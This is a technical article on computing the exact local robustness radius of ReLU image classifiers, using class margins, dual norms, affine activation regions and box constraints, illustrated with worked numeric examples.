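# The exact local robustness radius of a ReLU classifier: class margins, decision hyperplanes and dual norms

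## ReLU networks, class margins and perturbation norms

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Changes too small for a person to notice can change the prediction. The robustness radius of a classifier at a given input is the size of the smallest change that does this. In general, the radius takes a great deal of computation to find, but networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) are a partial exception. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is affine (a linear map plus a constant) on each one. If the nearest change of class lies in the same region as the input, the radius is the gap between two class scores divided by a norm of that gap's gradient.

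### Logits, ties and the robustness radius

The network maps an input x with d coordinates to a vector f(x) of K scores, called logits. Many classifiers then apply softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the predicted class c is the one with the largest logit, with or without softmax.

The logit margin of the predicted class c over a competing class s is f_c(x) − f_s(x). If the logits are 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, the margins of the first class are 1.5 and 3.0. A tie occurs where the smallest of the K − 1 margins falls to zero. Because the logits vary continuously with the input, every path from one predicted class to another passes through a tie.

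The distance to a tie depends on the margin relative to how fast it can shrink as the input changes, so the calculation also uses the margin's gradient with respect to the input (the margin gradient). The margin alone does not determine this distance, because doubling every weight and bias in the last layer doubles all the margins without moving any tie.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, define the robustness of a classifier at x as the solution of a minimisation problem over perturbations δ:

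r_p(x) = min ‖δ‖_p subject to f_s(x + δ) ≥ f_c(x + δ) for at least one s ≠ c, and x + δ ∈ C.

Here ‖δ‖_p is the size of the perturbation in a chosen norm, and C is the set of admissible inputs. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, C is the box [0,1]^d. Ignoring this constraint cannot increase the minimum, so a radius computed without the box is still safe for images, though it may be smaller than necessary.

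Definitions differ slightly between papers. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, take c to be the correct class and set the radius to zero for an input that the network already misclassifies. Here, c is the predicted class, so the radius measures the stability of the prediction whether or not it is correct. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, use the smallest distance at which the class differs. This gives the same radius unless a competitor's score equals the leading score without exceeding it.

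Most methods only bound the radius. An adversarial attack searches for a small perturbation that changes the class, and as *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) notes, the size of any such perturbation it finds is an upper bound. A certificate proves that no such perturbation exists within some distance, which is therefore a lower bound. These methods give the exact radius only when the two bounds are equal.

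### Three norms and their duals

The radius depends on how one measures a perturbation. Three norms dominate the work on ReLU networks:

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes of all coordinates. A limit on it caps the total change to an image, which may sit in one pixel or spread over many.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. It also caps a total, but it counts one large change more heavily than many small ones with the same sum.
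- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change of any coordinate. A limit of ε lets every pixel move by up to ε at once, however many pixels there are.

A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has dimension d = 784. Changing one pixel from black to white is a perturbation of size 1 in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 has size 7.84 in L1, 0.28 in L2 and 0.01 in L-infinity. The second perturbation is larger than the first in L1 but smaller in the other two norms, so a radius is meaningful only if its norm is specified. None of the three norms matches human vision. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a widely used paper on attacks, acknowledges that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly and leaves the search for a better one to future work.

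Each norm has a partner, its dual norm, which measures gradients instead of perturbations. Suppose a score changes by the inner product ⟨w, δ⟩ when the input changes by δ. The dual norm of w is the largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause:

‖w‖_q = max ⟨w, δ⟩ over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ 1, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The L2 norm is its own dual, while L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other. This can be checked by hand with w = (3, −4). Under an L-infinity limit of 1, each coordinate can change by 1, so the best perturbation is δ = (1, −1), which raises the score by 3 + 4 = 7, the L1 norm of w. Under an L1 limit of 1, it is best to put the whole change into the coordinate with the steeper slope, so δ = (0, −1) raises the score by 4, the L-infinity norm of w. Under an L2 limit of 1, the best perturbation points along w, so δ = (0.6, −0.8) raises the score by 5, the L2 norm of w.

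For a perturbation of any other size, the definition scales up to Hölder's inequality, |⟨w, δ⟩| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p.

### Fixing the activation pattern

A ReLU unit computes max(0, t), where its input t is called the pre-activation. The unit is on when t is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern at x is the list of which units are on and which are off.

Once the pattern is fixed, the ReLUs stop being nonlinear. The ReLUs of a layer then act as a diagonal matrix Σ, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. A network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and bias vectors b₁, b₂, b₃ becomes

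f(z) = W₃ Σ₂ (W₂ Σ₁ (W₁z + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying out gives f(z) = Vz + a, with

V = W₃ Σ₂ W₂ Σ₁ W₁ and a = W₃ Σ₂ W₂ Σ₁ b₁ + W₃ Σ₂ b₂ + b₃.

The formula holds for every input z with the same pattern as x. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proves the general case by induction over layers. If the pre-activations of one layer are affine in the input, they remain affine after multiplication by a fixed diagonal matrix and then by the next layer's weight matrix. Row c of V is the gradient of logit c, so the margin gradient against class s is V_c − V_s, which is constant wherever the pattern holds. Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients in training, returns this vector directly.

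The same calculation shows where the formula stops being valid. On the pattern of x, the pre-activation of each hidden unit is itself affine, say ⟨v_i, z⟩ + a_i for unit i. The unit keeps its state as long as this number keeps its sign. Writing σ_i = +1 for a unit that is on at x and −1 for one that is off, the affine region of x is

Q(x) = { z : σ_i (⟨v_i, z⟩ + a_i) ≥ 0 for every hidden unit i }.

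Each hidden unit contributes one inequality, which describes a half-space, the set of points on one side of a hyperplane. The intersection of these half-spaces is a convex polyhedron, which may extend to infinity but becomes a bounded polytope when restricted to the image box. The regions fit together face to face without gaps, and Jordan and colleagues show that, barring coincidences among the weights, crossing from one region to its neighbour flips exactly one ReLU. An input exactly on a boundary has no unique region, but such inputs fill no volume, and the usual treatment assumes that x is not one of them.

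*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives a small example network with two inputs, z₁ and z₂, two hidden layers of three units each, one output and no biases. The first hidden layer computes z₁, z₂ and −z₂, and applying ReLU to these gives h₁, h₂ and h₃. The second computes −h₁ + h₂ − h₃, h₂ and h₃, and applying ReLU to these gives g₁, g₂ and g₃. The output is g₁ − g₂ + g₃.

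At the input (2, 3), the first-layer pre-activations are 2, 3 and −3, so the units are on, on and off. The second-layer pre-activations are 1, 3 and 0, so those units are also on, on and off, and the output is 1 − 3 + 0 = −2. The matrix product for this pattern is V = (−1, 0) with a = 0, so the network computes −z₁ throughout the region. The first layer restricts the region to z₁ > 0 and z₂ > 0, and the second adds z₂ > z₁. The third second-layer unit has pre-activation zero on the entire region, so its inequality is 0 ≤ 0 and does not restrict the region further.

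The network has seven activation patterns, two of which occur only on lines. The other five cover the plane but produce only three different functions, because three neighbouring regions all compute −z₂. A ReLU can therefore change state without affecting the output. Partly for this reason, "linear region" has no single meaning in the literature; Stargalla and colleagues count six non-equivalent definitions in common use. The affine region Q(x) is defined by the activation pattern, not the function, so its boundary is sometimes closer to the input than the nearest point where the gradient of the scores changes. Using this boundary is conservative, because the affine formula holds at least until some unit changes state.

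### Which networks qualify

The argument requires only that every component be affine once a finite set of discrete choices, such as which ReLUs are active, is fixed. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, examine the usual layers of image classifiers, and most of them meet this condition. The dominant components of newer architectures don't meet it.

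| Component | Piecewise affine? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dense layer, convolution, average pooling | Yes | Affine everywhere; adds no boundary |
| Residual (skip) connection | Yes | Adds two affine functions |
| Batch normalisation at inference | Yes | Rescales with stored constants |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Yes | Two slopes; one boundary per unit |
| Max pooling | Yes | Copies one entry of each pool; boundary where the largest entry changes |
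| GELU | No | Multiplies t by the Gaussian distribution function of t, a smooth curve |
| Softmax attention | No | Mixes values with weights that are exponential functions of the input |
| Layer normalisation | No | Divides by the spread of the current activations, which varies with the input |

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small slope instead of zero, so the diagonal matrix holds that slope where it would hold a 0. Max pooling returns the largest entry of a small group, so the affine formula holds only while the same entry stays largest. Each comparison between that entry and another adds a half-space to Q(x), so computing the distance to the region's boundary from the ReLUs alone can overestimate it. Batch normalisation is a fixed affine map only after training, because during training its mean and variance depend on the other inputs in the batch.

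The exact result covers fully connected ReLU networks and the standard ReLU versions of convolutional, residual and densely connected image classifiers. It does not cover transformers, including vision transformers and practically all current large language models. Replacing GELU with ReLU in a transformer would not make the result apply, because attention and layer normalisation would remain. The result also does not cover some recent convolutional designs, such as ConvNeXt (2022), which uses both GELU and layer normalisation. For any of these excluded models, dividing a margin by the norm of its gradient gives only an estimate of the robustness radius.

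### Why one region is easy and the whole input space is hard

Inside one affine region every margin is affine, so finding the nearest tie takes at most K − 1 convex optimisation problems, one per competing class. Over the whole input space, the nearest tie may lie in any region, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Deciding whether an L-infinity perturbation of size at most ε reaches a tie is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP.

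Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) proved the hardness result in *Reluplex* by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of the three statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails, so a single ReLU encodes a clause. Finding an input that makes every clause equal 1 is therefore the same as solving the formula.

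Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out two gaps in the original proof. It did not bound the number of digits a solution might need, and its method for forcing real-valued inputs to behave like zeros and ones did not fully work. They repaired both and showed that the general problem, whether any input in one given set leads to an output in another, is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output.

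Even approximating the radius can be hard. For L1 perturbations, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of roughly ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

These are worst-case statements, and good solvers avoid much of the enumeration, but verification can still be slow on small networks. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with only 300 ReLUs. For one input, proving that no L-infinity perturbation of size 0.01 changed the output took 6 seconds, while the proof for size 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, about four hours. Solvers have improved a great deal since, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) still describes difficult instances as often infeasible within a reasonable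 compute budget.

Sälzer and Lange's proof also shows that the hard part of finding a bad input is choosing the activation pattern. Given the pattern at a bad input, a linear program can find such an input in polynomial time, which proves that one exists. At the input x, a single forward pass through the network computes the pattern.

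## A linear classifier: exact distances in L2, L-infinity and L1

Within an affine region, a ReLU network is a linear classifier. Each margin has the form m(z) = ⟨w, z⟩ + b, where w is the margin gradient and b is a constant. If this formula held over the whole input space, finding the robustness radius would take one division per competing class. For a real network, that result holds only when the nearest tie lies inside the region, but the division is the same. Both cases are more complicated in practice because there are usually more than two classes and pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

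### From Hölder's inequality to a distance

Start with a single competing class and an input x with a positive margin m(x). A perturbation δ changes the margin by ⟨w, δ⟩, so it produces a tie exactly when ⟨w, δ⟩ = −m(x). The inputs that satisfy this equation form the decision hyperplane. For any δ that reaches it, Hölder's inequality gives

m(x) = |⟨w, δ⟩| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, and therefore ‖δ‖_p ≥ m(x) / ‖w‖_q.

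No perturbation shorter than m(x)/‖w‖_q can reach the hyperplane, and one of exactly that length does. By the definition of the dual norm, there is a vector u of size 1 with ⟨w, u⟩ = ‖w‖_q. The perturbation δ = −(m(x)/‖w‖_q) u has the required length and lowers the margin by exactly m(x). The distance from x to the hyperplane is therefore

|⟨w, x⟩ + b| / ‖w‖_q.

If w is zero, the margin is the same everywhere and the distance is infinite.

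The direction u depends on the norm. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) gives a general expression for it, which in the present notation reads

u_i = sign(w_i) |w_i|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1), with sign(0) = 0.

With q = 2, u is w divided by its length. With q = 1, the exponent is zero, so every coordinate with a nonzero weight gets +1 or −1. As q grows towards infinity, the term for the largest weight increasingly dominates the others, so u concentrates on that coordinate. The table applies this to the earlier vector w = (3, −4), now with a margin of 10.

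| Perturbation norm | Dual norm of w | Distance | Perturbation that reaches the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 | 2 | (−1.2, 1.6): straight against w |
| L-infinity | 7 | about 1.43 | (−1.43, 1.43): equal steps, signs opposite to w |
| L1 | 4 | 2.5 | (0, 2.5): everything on the steepest coordinate |

Each perturbation lowers the margin by 10, and going slightly further in the same direction changes the class. The L2 solution is always unique. The L-infinity solution is not unique when some weight is zero, because that coordinate can move freely within the limit. The L1 solution is not unique when the largest weights are tied, because any split of the total among those coordinates lowers the margin by the same amount.

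On images, the three distances differ greatly. If a linear classifier of 28 × 28 images has a margin gradient of 0.1 or −0.1 at every pixel, an image with a margin of 2 has an L-infinity distance of 2/78.4, or about 0.026. Shifting each pixel by less than 3% of the brightness range is therefore enough to reach a tie. The L2 distance is 2/2.8, or about 0.71. The L1 distance is 2/0.1 = 20, equivalent to turning 20 pixels from black to white.

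### Where the formula comes from

The formula predates the study of adversarial examples. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used it to classify points from two overlapping sets by finding the plane that minimises the total distance to the points on the wrong side. Earlier methods minimised substitutes for that distance, whereas he started from a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm. Audet, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation*, note that others had already derived such formulas in other settings, but that Mangasarian appears to have been the first to use them explicitly to separate classes with a plane.

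His problem is much harder than computing one distance, but only because it requires choosing the plane, which is already fixed in a trained classifier. In L1, solving it takes 2n linear programs for points with n coordinates, and for every other p-norm a related decision problem is NP-complete.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, applied the same ratio to neural networks. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at the input, computed the smallest perturbation towards each competing class, and trained on the perturbed images. Their L1 formula has an undefined constant where the score gap should be and omits the sign of the steepest coordinate, so it needs correcting before use. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave a lower bound on the radius of any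 classifier with continuous gradients. For a linear classifier, the bound is tight and reduces to the margin divided by the dual norm.

Croce and colleagues apply the formula both to the hyperplanes around an input where two classes tie and to those where a ReLU changes state. They state it correctly, but their printed proof has the primal norm ‖w‖_p in two denominators where the dual norm ‖w‖_q belongs. The two norms are equal in L2, so the error has no effect there. In L-infinity, with w = (3, 3), dividing by the primal norm, 3, instead of the dual norm, 6, gives twice the true distance, so a safety guarantee based on it could be false.

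### Several classes

With K classes there are K − 1 hyperplanes, and the radius is the distance to the nearest one:

r_p(x) = min over s ≠ c of m_s(x) / ‖w_s‖_q,

where m_s is the margin of the predicted class c over class s and w_s is its gradient.

Huang and colleagues show that the minimum is correct. They point out that this needs an argument, because a third class may already have overtaken both c and s when the two tie, in which case s does not win. Suppose that the nearest hyperplane belongs to s, and that some other class t has strictly overtaken c at the tie point. The margin over t must then have crossed zero on the way there, so the hyperplane of t is nearer than that of s, which contradicts the choice of s. The formula thus gives the smallest perturbation that changes the class, but not in general the smallest one that produces a particular class.

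A small example shows how the choice of norm matters. Take an input x = (0.3, 0.9) and two competing classes, A and B, with margins

- against A: 4x₁ + 0.8 = 2.0, with gradient (4, 0);
- against B: 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.2 = 2.4, with gradient (3, 3).

| Norm | Distance to A | Distance to B | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2.0/4 = 0.5 | 2.4/4.243 ≈ 0.566 | 0.5, to A |
| L-infinity | 2.0/4 = 0.5 | 2.4/6 = 0.4 | 0.4, to B |
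| L1 | 2.0/4 = 0.5 | 2.4/3 = 0.8 | 0.5, to A |

Class A has the smaller margin, so it is the runner-up, but class B is nearer in L-infinity. The score for B depends on both coordinates, and an L-infinity perturbation can move both at once by the full amount. The score for A depends only on x₁, so also moving x₂ does not bring A any closer. Code that checks only the class with the second-highest score would report 0.5 and overstate the L-infinity radius by a quarter.

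The example also has both kinds of non-uniqueness. In L-infinity, any perturbation (−0.5, t) with |t| ≤ 0.5 is a shortest one that produces a tie between A and the original class. If t = 0, it reaches (−0.2, 0.9), where B trails the original class by 0.9. If t = −0.5, it reaches (−0.2, 0.4), where B leads the original class by 0.6, so A and the original class are no longer tied for first place. In L1, every way of dividing a total decrease of 0.8 between the two coordinates is a shortest perturbation that reaches a tie with B.

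### Keeping the input inside the image range

The point (−0.2, 0.9) has a negative first coordinate, so it is not a valid image if the coordinates are pixel values between 0 and 1. Within that range, 4x₁ + 0.8 is always at least 0.8, so class A is unreachable. A tie with B is still possible and requires x₁ + x₂ = 0.4, but x₁ can fall by only 0.3 before it reaches 0.

In L2, the restriction changes the best perturbation towards B from (−0.4, −0.4) to (−0.3, −0.5), which has length 0.583. The same perturbation is optimal in L-infinity, with size 0.5. In L1, the distance to B stays at 0.8, because lowering the second coordinate from 0.9 to 0.1 is enough on its own. The L2, L-infinity and L1 radii therefore rise from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.583, 0.5 and 0.8.

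Computing the unrestricted perturbation and then clipping the resulting point to the range may not produce a tie. Hein and Andriushchenko describe this method as the usual practice among attacks at the time. For B in L2, the unrestricted point is (−0.1, 0.5), and clipping moves it to (0, 0.5), where the margin is 0.3 instead of zero.

With the box there is no closed form, but the problem is still convex and has a simple structure, because only one constraint links the coordinates: together they must remove the whole margin. In L2, the task is to minimise ½‖δ‖₂² subject to ⟨w, δ⟩ ≤ −m(x) and −x_i ≤ δ_i ≤ 1 − x_i. Attaching a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the linking constraint turns the objective into

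½‖δ‖₂² + λ(⟨w, δ⟩ + m(x)).

For a fixed λ, this is a sum of separate terms, one per coordinate, plus a constant. Each coordinate has the solution δ_i = −λw_i, or the nearer limit of its range if −λw_i lies outside it. All d unknowns now depend only on λ, and the dual problem is to find the best λ by raising it from zero until the margin reaches zero.

In the example, both coordinates fall at the same rate until λ = 0.1, when x₁ reaches zero. By then each has fallen by 0.3 and the margin has dropped from 2.4 to 0.6. After that only x₂ moves, and it has to fall a further 0.2, which it does at λ = 1/6. If every coordinate with a nonzero weight reaches its limit while the margin is still positive, the class is unreachable, as A is here.

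Between these events the margin falls linearly in λ, so an algorithm needs only to sort the values of λ at which coordinates reach their limits and then solve one linear equation. Hein and Andriushchenko give such algorithms for all three norms, each taking time proportional to d log d. For L-infinity, every coordinate moves against the sign of its weight by a common step size t, or as far as its range allows, and t is the only unknown. For L1, the algorithm greedily pushes the coordinate with the largest |w_i| to its limit, then the next largest, and stops partway through the coordinate that uses up the margin. The last line of the printed L-infinity algorithm swaps the signs and would increase the margin, so implementations should follow the proof of the lemma instead.

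The box tends to matter most in L1. The unrestricted solution puts the whole change on one pixel, but no pixel can change by more than 1. If the unrestricted L1 distance exceeds 1, the perturbation therefore has to spread to other pixels, and the distance grows if those pixels have smaller weights.

A ReLU network has one region-boundary hyperplane per hidden unit as well as its decision hyperplanes, and Croce and colleagues avoid solving the box problem for most of them. They first compute all the unrestricted distances, then solve the box problems in ascending order of those distances. They can stop once the smallest box distance found so far is no greater than the next unrestricted distance, because the box never shortens a distance and so no later hyperplane can be closer. In the L-infinity example, B comes first, with an unrestricted distance of 0.4 and a box distance of 0.5. A comes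 next, with an unrestricted distance of 0.5, so it cannot be closer than B and needs no box calculation.

They report that including the box raised their lower bounds for ReLU networks by 20% on average. Including it can also change whether the method gives an exact radius for an image or only a lower bound, because that depends on whether a decision hyperplane or a region boundary is nearer, and the box can change which one is.

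### Why the ratio needs logits and their margin gradient

Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant doesn't move the points where classes tie. It also leaves the ratio unchanged, because the margin and its gradient scale by the same factor. If every logit in the example is ten times as large, the L2 distance to A is 20/40, which is still 0.5. Adding the same function to every logit changes neither the ties nor the ratio, because the function cancels in the differences between logits.

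The second invariance fails if one bounds the two logits separately. Suppose the predicted class has logit gradient (13, 10) and class B has (10, 7). The margin gradient is (3, 3), with L2 length 4.24, so a margin of 2.4 gives an exact distance of 0.566. The separate gradients have lengths 16.4 and 12.2, and dividing the margin by their sum gives only 0.084. This is still a valid lower bound, but it is small mainly because the separate lengths include slopes that the two classes share, which cannot change the prediction.

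Rescaling the inputs changes the radius. An L-infinity radius of 0.01 for pixels between 0 and 1 becomes 2.55 for pixels between 0 and 255. Some pipelines divide each colour channel by its own standard deviation, and a radius computed after that step applies to the normalised input, not to the original image.

Training code usually computes the gradient of the loss, so it is natural to ask whether that would serve instead. For a correctly classified input, the cross-entropy loss, the standard training objective for classifiers, is

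ℓ = log(1 + Σ_s exp(−m_s)), with gradient −Σ_s p_s w_s,

where p_s is the softmax probability of class s and the sums run over the competing classes. The gradient is thus a mixture of all the margin gradients, and each enters with a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

At x = (0.3, 0.9), the probabilities of A and B are about 0.11 and 0.07, and the loss gradient is about −(0.66, 0.22), with L2 length 0.70. Dividing the smallest margin by 0.70 gives 2.9, nearly six times the true radius of 0.5. Dividing the loss itself, 0.204, by 0.70 gives 0.29, which is too small. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves the true radius at 0.5, but raises the first estimate above 200 million and lowers the second to 0.025. The gradient's direction is also slightly wrong, since a step along it reaches a tie after 0.53 instead of 0.50.

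With two classes, the loss gradient and the margin gradient are parallel, so only the length is wrong. The value of the loss then determines the margin. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, write the L2 radius of two-class logistic regression as −log(exp(ℓ) − 1)/‖w‖₂. The numerator is the margin, recovered from the loss, but the denominator is still the length of the margin gradient. With K classes, the loss fixes the smallest margin only to within log(K − 1), which is about 2.2 for ten classes. (Their multiclass proposition prints its lower and upper bounds in the wrong order.)

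Using softmax probabilities instead of logits can also give the wrong radius, although the two tie at exactly the same inputs. Huang and colleagues applied the ratio to probabilities. On the example above, their L2 procedure gives about 0.76, but the true radius is 0.5. The error arises because probabilities are nonlinear functions of the input even when the logits are linear.

This hardly mattered for their purpose, since they wanted damaging training examples and not a guarantee. They tested the perturbations on LeNet, a small convolutional network with 99.1% validation accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. At equal L2 size, perturbations from probability differences reduced accuracy slightly but consistently more than perturbations along the loss gradient. Both reduced it much more than perturbations built from the signs of the loss gradient, as expected, since the sign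 method is designed for L-infinity and the comparison used L2. They still chose the loss for training, because it needs one gradient and the probabilities need K. Computing a robustness radius requires the margin gradient of every competing class that might be nearest, so a single loss gradient is not enough.

### An application: linear heads on sparse projections

The linear formula also applies to any multi-stage model that is linear from input to score. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) uses it to study a defence that compresses an image before classifying it. A matrix W maps the image to a short list of features, and a classifier, called the head, takes only these features as input.

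They compare two ways of choosing W. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the training images vary most, and each direction normally uses nearly every pixel. Sparse PCA finds similar directions but limits the total size of the weights, which makes many of them zero or nearly zero.

With a linear head that has weights u and bias b, the score is ⟨u, Wx⟩ + b, so the margin gradient with respect to the image is Wᵀu. For two classes, the radii are

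m(x)/‖Wᵀu‖₁ in L-infinity and m(x)/‖Wᵀu‖₂ in L2.

For several classes, Wᵀ(u_c − u_s) replaces Wᵀu, and the radius is the smallest of the resulting ratios. Steunou and colleagues prove that no smaller perturbation changes the class. Perturbations that attain equality in Hölder's inequality reach the decision boundary at this radius, so the radii are exact if pixels may take any value. If pixels must stay within the image box, the radii are lower bounds. Computing them takes a forward pass and a matrix-vector product. Steunou and colleagues propose reporting the share of test images certified at each radius, which allows a comparison that does not depend on any attack.

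They argue that sparsity shrinks both dual norms and so enlarges both radii. The argument works better for L-infinity than for L2, because in their formulation every row of W has an L2 norm of 1 under either method. If a single feature weights all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image equally, each weight is 1/28 and the L1 norm of the row is 28. If it weights only 49 pixels equally, each weight is 1/7 and the L1 norm is 7. For the same margin, the L-infinity radius is then four times as large and the L2 radius is unchanged.

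With several features, replacing PCA with sparse PCA cannot improve the L2 bound that Steunou and colleagues use. PCA's rows are orthogonal and have length 1, so the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector is exactly 1, and no matrix with rows of length 1 can have a smaller maximum factor. The radius for a particular head and image can still improve.

The comparison reverses for L1 perturbations, which their certificates do not cover. In the single-feature example, the largest weight rises from 1/28 to 1/7, so for the same margin the L1 radius falls to a quarter of its value. Concentrating the score on fewer pixels makes the classifier more robust to small changes everywhere but less robust to large changes in a few pixels. The margin would also change, since the head receives different features, so determining which projection is more robust requires computing the full ratio on trained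 models.

Their experiments cover MNIST and a two-class task based on CIFAR-10. They attack the classifiers in L-infinity and L2, with and without access to the model's gradients, and report that accuracy falls more gradually with sparse PCA than with PCA, while accuracy on unmodified images stays competitive. The exact certificates do not apply to these classifiers, because their heads are small non-linear networks. For such heads, the theory only bounds how fast the scores can change, by the product of a sensitivity constant for the head and a norm of W. If the head consists of ReLU layers, the exact distance formula still applies inside each affine region, with the margin gradient taken through both the head and the projection.

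## A two-unit ReLU network: when the formula is exact and when it fails

A ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough for checking every distance by hand. Take two classes with the scores

f₁ = 3 and f₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − 1).

The first unit changes state on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 and the second on the line x₁ = 1. These lines divide the plane into four affine regions, each with its own formula for f₂.

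| First unit | Second unit | f₂ in the region | Gradient of f₂ | Tie with f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ = 3 |
| on | on | 4x₁ + x₂ − 3 | (4, 1) | 4x₁ + x₂ = 6 |
| off | on | 3x₁ − 3 | (3, 0) | x₁ = 2 |
| off | off | 0 | (0, 0) | none |

The true tie line therefore has three straight pieces, which meet at (1, 2) and (2, −2). The network predicts class 1 below and to the left of it, and class 2 above and to the right. Dividing a margin by the dual norm of its gradient gives the distance to the full line through one of these pieces. The rest of that line is not part of the true tie line, so the formula can give the distance to a point where the two classes don't tie.

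### The theorem and its proof

Croce and colleagues decide whether this has happened by comparing two numbers. The region-boundary distance d_B is the distance to the nearest hyperplane on which a hidden unit changes state, and the hyperplane distance d_D is the distance to the nearest decision hyperplane:

d_B(x) = min over hidden units i of |⟨v_i, x⟩ + a_i| / ‖v_i‖_q,

d_D(x) = min over s ≠ c of m_s(x) / ‖w_s‖_q.

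Their theorem has two cases:

- If d_D ≤ d_B, then the robustness radius r_p(x) equals d_D.
- If d_B < d_D, then r_p(x) is at least d_B.

In both cases the smaller of the two distances is a local certificate: no tie lies closer to x than that.

The proof first shows that the ball of radius d_B around x lies inside the affine region Q(x). If ‖z − x‖_p ≤ d_B, then by Hölder's inequality the affine expression of unit i changes by at most ‖v_i‖_q d_B between x and z. By the definition of d_B, this bound is at most |⟨v_i, x⟩ + a_i|. The expression can therefore reach zero but cannot change sign, so z satisfies every inequality that defines Q(x).

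For a unit in a deeper layer, the affine expression equals the true pre-activation only while all earlier units keep their states. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) handles this by induction. The first-layer expressions are correct everywhere. If none of them changes sign, the second-layer expressions are also correct, and so on through the network.

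The ball may touch the boundary of the region, where some pre-activation is exactly zero. A ReLU with zero pre-activation outputs zero whether we count it as on or off, so the affine formula for the scores holds on the whole closed ball.

Now let z be any point with ‖z − x‖_p < min(d_D, d_B). The affine formula is correct at z. From x to z, each margin m_s falls by at most ‖w_s‖_q ‖z − x‖_p, which is less than m_s(x) if w_s ≠ 0. If w_s = 0, the margin doesn't change. Every margin is therefore still positive at z, so r_p(x) ≥ min(d_D, d_B). This proves the second case and half of the first.

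For the other half, suppose that d_D ≤ d_B. The linear calculation gives a point z* at distance exactly d_D where the nearest margin is zero under the affine formula. This point is in the ball, so the formula gives the network's true output there, and the network's margin is also zero. Hence r_p(x) is at most d_D, which matches the lower bound, so r_p(x) = d_D.

When d_D = d_B, z* can lie on the boundary of the region. The margin may rise again in the next region, so the two classes can tie without the prediction ever changing. The theorem still holds because the radius counts a tie as a failure. When d_D is strictly smaller than d_B, the class changes, since a slightly longer step in the same direction stays in the region and makes the margin negative. Croce and colleagues include equality in their theorem but assume strict inequality in the printed proof. The closed-ball argument covers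 both cases.

The theorem also holds when inputs are restricted to valid images, provided that both distances are computed within the box. Hölder's inequality no longer gives the distances, but a path argument replaces it. If z is a valid image closer to x than the box version of d_B, the segment from x to z stays in the box. If a unit changed state along the segment, its pre-activation would be zero at some point on it. That point would be a valid image on the unit's hyperplane and closer to x than the box version of d_B, which contradicts the definition of that distance.

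Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, prove the same lower bound for L2 and call it the simplex certificate. They consider separately whether the closest adversarial example lies inside or outside the region, which is not known beforehand, and claim only a lower bound in either case. Croce and colleagues' version is more useful here because comparing two computable numbers shows when the bound equals the radius.

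### Redundant hyperplanes and zero gradients

Every hidden unit contributes an inequality to Q(x), but some inequalities may be redundant, meaning that the others imply them. If the example network had a third unit ReLU(x₁ − 5), its line x₁ = 5 would lie beyond x₁ = 1 from (0.5, 0.5) and would not bound the region. One might worry that such a hyperplane could pass close to x and make d_B too small.

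A hyperplane that never touches the region cannot be the nearest one. Let z be the nearest point on the nearest hyperplane, at distance d_B. By the first step of the proof, z belongs to Q(x), and the pre-activation of that hyperplane's unit is zero at z, so z lies on the region's boundary. The minimum over all units is therefore the true distance to the boundary. We can compute it without identifying the redundant inequalities, which in high dimensions would take a linear program for each inequality.

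Units that change state without affecting the scores do bound the region, so they can still make d_B smaller than it needs to be.

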